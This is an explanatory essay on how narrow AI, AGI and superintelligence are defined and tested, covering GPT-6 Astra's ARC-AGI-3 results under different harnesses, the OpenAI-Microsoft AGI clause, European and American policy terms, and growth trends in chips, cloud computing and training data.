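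Burnell and colleagues don't combine the percentiles into a single score. A system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 20th on memory would average the 91st percentile, but they would expect it to fail at some things that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each. That corresponds to definitions of AGI that refer to the median person, but not to those that require the skill of a practising professional.

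The design is less suited to identifying superintelligence. Even a system that outscored everyone in the sample would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. A thousand adults chosen at random would probably not include a leading mathematician, let alone the large teams of experts that some definitions of ASI refer to.

The framework's three example profiles are all of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues did not think existing tests were good enough to profile a real one. They found large gaps in the tests for four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition). Many of the good tests for the other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues are working with academic researchers on private replacements.

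### AlphaFold and AlphaZero

Specialised systems are much easier to classify. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers could test it on unseen cases because a regular competition uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. No person can predict these shapes nearly as well without a computer, so AlphaFold is superhuman at this task. It is still ANI because its abilities are narrow. It cannot discuss a protein, plan an experiment or read a paper, and later versions that also model DNA and other molecules are only slightly broader.

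The second step matters for AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The learning program covers all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the network that plays chess cannot play Go. AlphaZero is narrow whether we count the learning program or a single network as the system, because three board games are a small family of tasks.

AlphaZero fares better under a definition based on learning, since it taught itself each game from the rules alone. But it needed those rules in exact form and played millions of games against itself, whereas a person can learn to play passable shogi in an afternoon. It therefore fits poorly with definitions that require learning as efficiently as people do.

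### One model, two scores

A frontier model is harder to place, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of system. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Before releasing the test, the foundation had about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is stricter than a median of all players because it leaves out those who gave up.

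ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. The table gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

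| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning did. The technology news site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at full effort. On the games that both set-ups solved, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used roughly half as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

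ARC Prize treats the two results as measuring different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter result shows how well the model does with the help its developer built for it. The adapter result is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, since the human players remembered their earlier moves without having to write them down, but only the Standard result is suitable for comparing Astra with other models.

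OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9 percent. This is true of Astra with the adapter but not in the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7 percent. Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it did the same. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's score is still eight times Sol's.

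With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so Astra meets the standard on these games. Efficiency here refers to the number of actions, not cost. The foundation paid participants about $18 per completed game, while Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, so people were cheaper unless the test contained almost a thousand games.

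ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. One such test can settle little about whether a system is AGI. In the AGI Score, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC tests under on-the-spot reasoning, where full marks would have raised GPT-5's total from 57 to 60.

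Results on ARC-AGI-3 also show how quickly a jagged profile can change. In July 2026 the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found it remarkable that a model able to refute a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős solved fewer than one in ten games that ordinary people can beat. Its predecessor had scored 0.43 percent. Astra closed most of the gap within two months, so a profile should state when the system was tested.

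### Whether AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said people would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold, so both claims fail at the first step.

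Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remarks as a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of later phones, and Astra might begin an AGI era without passing any test of AGI. That may prove right, but it doesn't help classify Astra today.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Huang and the physicist who invented the term "AGI" (presumably Gubrud) had both said by April 2026 that AGI was here, so Huang's claim did not depend on Astra. At that time the best models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells chips to AI companies. Aguilera Briones makes the fair point that such an interest doesn't make a definition false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard.

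A better argument that current models qualify as AGI starts from the range of what they can do. Genewein and colleagues list work that AI systems did in 2026, including producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The median adult, their standard for AGI, could do none of this. Even so, they describe AGI as still to come. Their list is a selection of successes, mostly in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the result. It does not show how well the same systems do the ordinary tasks that the median adult manages every day.

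At the other extreme, IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* states that narrow AI is the only kind that exists. It classes ChatGPT as narrow because the program is "limited to the single task of text-based chat". But many different tasks can be done through text. An employee who worked entirely by e-mail could still translate contracts, check accounts and write software. The description is also out of date, since GPT-5 scored points for handling images and speech.

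IBM has better grounds for denying that current systems are AGI. Its definition requires an AGI to be able to learn any intellectual task that a person can, without people retraining it. A model that cannot store new memories would struggle to do that. But it is a mistake to assume that everything short of AGI must be narrow.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that most experts still consider ChatGPT narrow, but they cite no survey. They define narrow AI as performing "a single narrow function", but their description of ChatGPT a few lines later doesn't fit this definition, since they say it excels in reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge.

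The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also disputes that Astra is AGI, as the newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, and under that definition anyone who claims AGI has the burden of proof. GPT-5 scored 43 points short of AGI, and success on ARC-AGI-3 would add only a few points. His position would be weaker under a definition that requires a system to perform only most tasks.

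The table applies several definitions to Astra.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ANI: one task or a small family | Games, mathematics, programming, computer use | Not narrow |
| AGI: learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, with the adapter | Met on these games, unproven elsewhere |
| AGI: 100% across the ten abilities of the AGI Score | No published score | Unproven |
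| AGI: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Strong results on selected professional tasks | Unproven |
| ASI: far exceeds people at virtually everything | Exceptional results in a few fields | Not shown |

The closest category for Astra is Emerging AGI, from Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. This label is based on Astra's weak or untested abilities, so it understates what Astra can do in some fields, where it is far above that level.

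The second row would have looked very different a year earlier. Aguilera Briones judged that then-current models did not qualify under definitions based on learning, based partly on a best score of 24 percent in the 2025 ARC competition. That judgment needs reassessing, but no newer figures are available for the judgment based on the AGI Score.

### The AI effect

Supporters of the view that AGI has arrived can reply that sceptics keep raising the standard. People often stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, which is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the best-known version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central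 problems in AI and are now ordinary phone features. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics objected that it had relied on brute force rather than understanding.

The AI effect may partly explain why people call chatbots narrow, but a change of standard is not always a bias. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, which showed that chess was a poor test of generality, so people were right to drop the test. Changing the standard is justified when critics can explain why the old test failed to measure what they cared about, rather than only objecting that a machine has passed it.

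ARC Prize can defend itself on this point, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its method still partly resembles Tesler's remark, since each test targets what the foundation calls the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and the foundation releases a harder test as AI catches up. It is already planning the next one, which may cover open-ended invention and AI that improves itself. Unlike Tesler's definition, the search for gaps could end. If nobody could find a skill that people learn more efficiently than the machine, the machine would be AGI by ARC Prize's own definition.

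## How contracts, companies and governments use the categories

An assessor can leave the verdict on a model at "unproven", but a contract that ends a payment when AGI arrives requires a yes or a no. OpenAI and Microsoft signed such a contract, then changed how they would decide whether AGI had arrived, and later dropped the question.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore stop at AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, notes that such an agreement needs a more concrete standard than the OpenAI Charter's "most economically valuable work". Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had arrived, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft,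 which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the companies had not disclosed, contained a financial test for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI achieves AGI only when it has developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors are entitled, about $100 billion. This report and Fortune's can both be correct if OpenAI was to apply the test itself.

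Profit is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", although "able to generate" could be met by a forecast. But because profit measures commercial success, a narrow system could pass by selling very well, and a system that matched every professional could fail if competitors forced its price down. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until the technology could repay them.

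The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. If it came before 2030, it would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to them before then.

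In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft both published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

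| Terms | Who decides whether AGI exists | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly with a test of about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and rights to research methods end |
| April 2026 | No one | Nothing in the published terms |

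The April statement does not contain the term AGI. Willison and The Decoder took this to mean the clause was gone, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later confirmed that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". However, the statement does not explain what happened to the expert panel or to Microsoft's rights to research methods.

Brockman made that remark at the September 2026 launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra, which he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept"; *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from another report. *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's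 GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

*OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, counts 129 days between the amended deal and Brockman's announcement of an AGI era, and suggests reading the two dates together. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would have stopped if the panel had verified it. By September 2026, Brockman could make his announcement without any review. But the dates do not show that money prompted it, and the amendment also removed a financial reason for declaring AGI.

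### Superintelligence as a company goal

While AGI was disappearing from the contract, company leaders were adopting a more ambitious term, superintelligence. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. He said it was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". He described this goal by its effects, mainly much faster scientific discovery, and gave no threshold for reaching it.

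Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. A month later, in a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, he described an AI that knows its user well and helps with that person's goals. He contrasted this with a centrally directed superintelligence that automates all valuable work. The contrast is based on who controls the technology and what they use it for, not on how much better than people the system must be or at how many tasks.

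Microsoft was contractually barred from pursuing AGI alone or with other partners until the October 2025 terms gave it that right. Nine days after OpenAI announced those terms, the head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced his own superintelligence team. He called his aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people, works within limits and tends to focus on particular domains, such as medical diagnosis. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes Microsoft's later work on its own models.

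A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis but did little else would fit Suleyman's description. It would count as superhuman narrow AI in the grid of Morris and colleagues, alongside AlphaFold. Microsoft could therefore reach its stated goal without building AGI or ASI. Altman's phrase comes closest to the usual meaning of ASI, while Zuckerberg's could apply to a good assistant at almost any level of ability. The three companies' progress towards "superintelligence" is therefore progress towards three different things.

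### European law without the three labels

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This category resembles the "general" side of the distinction between narrow and general AI, but its definition does not require comparison with people. The Act does not use "narrow AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence" as legal categories.

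"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a more concrete test. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that exceeds this figure but does only a narrow task, such as playing chess, does not qualify.

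The Act adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class, and the Commission can add models below it. The underlying criterion is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard of comparison is other AI rather than people.

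Applying the threshold requires arithmetic, not a theory of intelligence. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a moderate assumption for recent chips, 100,000 of them would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. Astra would then fall under the presumption whether or not anyone accepted Brockman's claim about AGI.

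However, compute measures what a model can do only indirectly. A developer who found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute might stay below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice and add the model itself. Placing a model in the class also does not determine whether the developer may release it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Europe has no check before release and that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary.

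### American policy with a label but no threshold

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that the new term means, for now, the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. It includes e-mail spam filters, so official American usage now classes these examples of ANI as Super Intelligence.

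The order binds only the executive branch, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* points out, and leaves statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. But it states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies, so Arnold & Porter advises companies to check their wording in proposals and filings.

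Trump's own statements go further than his order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) reports that in late November he wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory. He was complaining about a television journalist. The SEC regulates financial markets and might be able to influence the wording of company filings, but it does not regulate what journalists say.

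The order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, including whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can enact the proposal. If Congress replaced the existing definition throughout federal law with one limited to highly capable systems, statutes that now cover ordinary AI software might stop covering it.

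On the day he signed the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, check those controls internally, bring in an outside auditor and give oversight to an independent committee of the board. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text at length, and Arnold & Porter set out its provisions, but neither account includes a definition of superintelligence. The commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", however capable those models are.

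The accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. Arnold & Porter still warn that a company that breaks its public commitments could face claims of deceptive practices, and that customers might write the same controls into their contracts. In such a dispute, a court would have to decide whether the company had carried out its controls and audits, but not whether it had built a superintelligence.

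The word is also used in diplomacy. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese president Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. But China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

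The US government had not yet officially defined the term, because Trump signed his order four days after the announcement. If Super Intelligence just means AI, as it does in the order, the two names describe the same talks. If it means ASI, the American name covers only systems that do not yet exist, while the Chinese name also covers those already in use.

### Money, inevitability and accountability

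Days before Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief executive reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Siegler agrees that it has become a marketing term and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it as one. Sociologists of technology make a broader criticism that applies even when everyone is sincere. Harro van Lente's *Promising Technology* (1993) describes how a promise about a technology can become a requirement once enough people accept it. Researchers use the promise to get funding, funders then expect results, and competitors join in for fear of being left behind.

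The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied similar reasoning to Moore's law in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Chip makers expected the trend to continue and planned their research and investment to keep up with it, which helped keep it going. If the same is true of AI, steady growth may partly result from companies' spending decisions and could change when those decisions do, which is a reason not to treat it as a law of nature.

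Critics also say the labels make one future seem inevitable. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, called AGI "the argument to end all arguments" and argued that its promise helps companies deflect questions about the drawbacks of present systems. Trump's remarks at the signing of the accord show how the label can support such reasoning. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place. If that were true, slowing down or building something else would mean defeat. But he did not say what winning would mean, and his own order applies the label to software that agencies already use.

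It is harder to show how much money the labels attract by themselves, because investors in OpenAI were also buying a share of a company with products and rapidly growing revenue. The criticism that the labels make superintelligence seem inevitable has better support, because the sequence from narrow to general to superintelligent makes the last stage look like the natural next step. Suleyman's preference for specialised systems shows that companies can pursue a different goal, although he still calls his own goal superintelligence.

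Defenders of the labels can reply that a public goal gives outsiders something to check. Tech Trenches made such a check using OpenAI's Charter, which has kept the same definition of AGI since 2018. By that definition, the most relevant evidence should come from tests of economically valuable work. OpenAI has such a test, GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found no GDPval result for Astra in the launch announcement or in the system card, the technical document published with the model. Tech Trenches concedes that the omission does not disprove the claim, and that even a high score would not prove it, because the tasks are much shorter than whole jobs.

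Outsiders can do this kind of checking only if the company has published its definition and they can connect it to a test. The Charter's definition is public, and GDPval is at least a partial test of it. The reported $100 billion threshold was more precise, but the public could not hold OpenAI to it while the agreement was secret. Zuckerberg published his goal of personal superintelligence but did not state a level of ability, so no test result could show that Meta had missed it.

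## Measuring the growth of chips, cloud computing and data

Outsiders can count chips, cloud computing and data, so their growth is easier to check than a company's progress towards superintelligence. But popular accounts often cite transistors, internet traffic and stored bytes, which don't measure what AI developers need, namely cheap calculations, many chips that work together, and data a model can learn from.

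### Chips

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found the chip maker Intel, observed that the number on a chip had doubled every year. He later changed the period to two years. *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017) reported Intel's estimate that the doubling might last only five more years. It was mainly clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, that levelled off in the early 2000s, although the paper says transistor counts did. Clock speed matters less for AI, which gains from doing many calculations at once.

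For AI, a better measure is how much calculation a dollar buys. Genewein and colleagues estimate that this has grown about 1.5x a year over six decades, doubling every 1.7 years. Scott and colleagues collected older estimates of how fast computing performance and its cost improved, which range from about 33 to 55 percent a year depending on the period and measure.

The gains continued after Intel's five years were up. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. It gives the example of Nvidia's recent GB300, which costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

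Much of this comes from taking the GPU's parallel design further. A neural network mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, so an AI chip has small multiplier circuits in the space that an ordinary processor needs for handling varied instructions.

Designers have also shortened the numbers that chips calculate with, from 32 bits to 16 and then 8. Shorter numbers are less exact, but neural networks tolerate the loss, and each calculation needs less circuitry and memory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares two machines, Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, that perform similarly on the 64-bit calculations of traditional science. Eagle, which has AI chips, is almost seven times as fast on 8-bit calculations. This source of growth will run out, because some systems already use 4-bit numbers and few bits are left to remove.

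Memory is a more immediate limit. A chip has to fetch a language model's parameters from memory to produce each new token, and its multipliers sit idle until the parameters arrive. Faster memory can therefore help more than faster multipliers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year by a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, but only 2.6x in calculations per second.

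By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. A memory shortage therefore raises chip prices, and it can delay production even when factories could make more processors.

Analysts add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that became the standard for AI in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total for all AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

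Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Its doubling time rose from under five months to nine. Growth since 2024 fits an exponential curve at this slower rate. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Performance per dollar grows 1.5x a year, which explains only part of the 2.5x annual growth. Buyers must also have increased their spending about 1.7x a year.

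### Cloud computing

Pooling machines lets many customers share them, so fewer stand idle, and lets one customer use thousands at once. Using so many machines together made today's largest models possible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4. A single chip performing 400 trillion useful FLOP a second would take almost 40,000 years to do this, while 200,000 such chips would take about ten weeks.

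Early measures of the cloud did not isolate this ability. Scott and colleagues cited forecasts that cloud traffic would grow by 30 percent a year from 2015 to 2020 and that spending on cloud services would rise from $122 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in 2020. Both forecasts include much that is unrelated to AI, such as office software.

Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers, large groups of AI chips on one site. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5x a year, power needs 2.0x and hardware cost 1.9x. Performance rose because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because companies keep many details secret.

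The table compares the leading machines at the start and end of the period.

| | Summit (2019) | Colossus (2025) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 7x |
| 16-bit calculations per second | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57x |
| Power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 23x |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35x |

The leading supercomputers grew mainly because their owners spent more. Colossus had 57 times Summit's performance but cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.6x in almost six years. At 1.5x a year, it would have risen about tenfold. The comparison is rough, partly because public laboratories such as Summit's owner often get bigger discounts. But across all 57 machines, the trends were 2.5x a year for performance and 1.9x for cost, which still implies that performance per dollar improved only about 1.3x a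 year.

The largest data centers have since grown faster. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 the record was held by Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had more power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

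Current plans suggest a slower pace. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would be a doubling time of nearly 11 months from Colossus 2. However, builders can take a site from empty land to operation in under two years, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes, so a larger, unannounced site could still overtake Hyperion.

Cloud growth and chip growth are mostly the same growth. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. When one of them installs a new chip, that chip counts toward both chip sales and cloud capacity. If each grew 2.5x in a year, multiplying them as separate inputs would give 6.25x, which counts the same chips twice. Renting and pooling make chips more useful, but once a company can run a large cluster well, further growth requires more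 or better chips.

That growth depends on money and electricity. Quartz (2026) reports that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 84 percent, from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, with $600 billion to $700 billion projected for 2026. Tom's Hardware later put their 2026 plans at about $725 billion. This growth is well below the 2.5x a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate for investment in AI hardware over the past decade. If the 2025 total grew 2.5x a year, it would reach about $40 trillion in 2030, roughly a third of the world's current annual output.

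Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main limit. If their trends continue, the leading supercomputer of 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think chip makers could supply the chips and investors the money. But no existing industrial site uses that much power, and permits, equipment and local opposition could all cause delays. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts. That matches the trend for 2028, but power would have to quadruple again by 2030 to keep up with it.

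Companies can get around the limit at any one site by spreading a training run over several, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have. More efficient chips also help, but supercomputers do only about a third more calculation per watt each year, which is small compared with growth of 2.5x.

### Data

"Big data" usually refers to the number of bytes that people and machines create or store. According to a popular statistic, 90 percent of the world's data comes from the last two years. Miailhe and Hodes repeat it in a note to *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence* and credit IBM. If it was true, the total had grown tenfold in two years, or about 3.2x a year.

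But Miailhe and Hodes also put the growth of big data at a little over 50 percent a year. At 50 percent, the total would grow 2.25x in two years, and about 56 percent of it would be new. It would take nearly six years for new data to make up 90 percent of the total, so the two figures cannot both describe the same data. The claim that 90 percent of data was created in the last two years also cannot stay true for long without extraordinary growth, because the total would have to grow tenfold every two years, or 100,000-fold every decade. Anyone who repeats the claim should say which two years it refers to.

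Even an accurate count of bytes would be a poor measure of how much a model can learn. Copies add bytes without adding information, and video takes far more space than text, which is what language models mainly learn from. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of public text written by people at a few hundred trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, 400 trillion tokens would fill 1.6 petabytes. The music service Spotify alone has 10 petabytes of data, according to Miailhe and Hodes's note.

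Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training sets to match this stock between 2026 and 2032 if development trends continued. It could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrain" their models, which means training a small model on extra data so that it performs well but stays cheap to run.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and it is most efficient to increase both at the same rate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, so efficient training would need about 2.2x (the square root of 5) as many tokens each year. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024. A developer starting from that number and increasing it 2.2x a year would need 400 trillion in about 2028.

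Edge's early 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* argued that a lack of data had been holding AI back all along. It found that six well-known advances came on average 18 years after their key algorithms but less than three years after their key datasets. For example, Google's GoogLeNet, which recognised objects almost as well as people in 2014, used a 25-year-old type of algorithm and a four-year-old collection of labelled images.

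Six cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence. The essay does not count datasets that led to no breakthrough, and it does not compare the dates with advances in computing power, which also helped the old algorithms work. One of its datasets was in fact more than fifty Atari games. DeepMind's program learned by playing them, so it produced its own training data.

Developers now use this approach to get past the shortage of text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which other models have written. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly by using data from models' own activity in simulations and the real world.

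The shortage has not visibly slowed training so far. In November 2026, within the period when Villalobos and colleagues thought text might run out, Epoch AI still put the growth of training compute at 5x a year. But that figure is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent change.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to generate reliable data on whether a business plan was wise or a novel was good. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, because the model has to produce every attempt before learning from it. A developer with enough chips can therefore make up for some missing data, but its progress then depends even more on chips.

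### Combining the factors

Genewein and colleagues combine three growth rates into one for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method needs a third as many calculations to reach the same result, the same chips can do three times as much useful work. The yearly rates are 1.5x for calculations per dollar, 2.5x for spending on hardware and 3x for algorithms:

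1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

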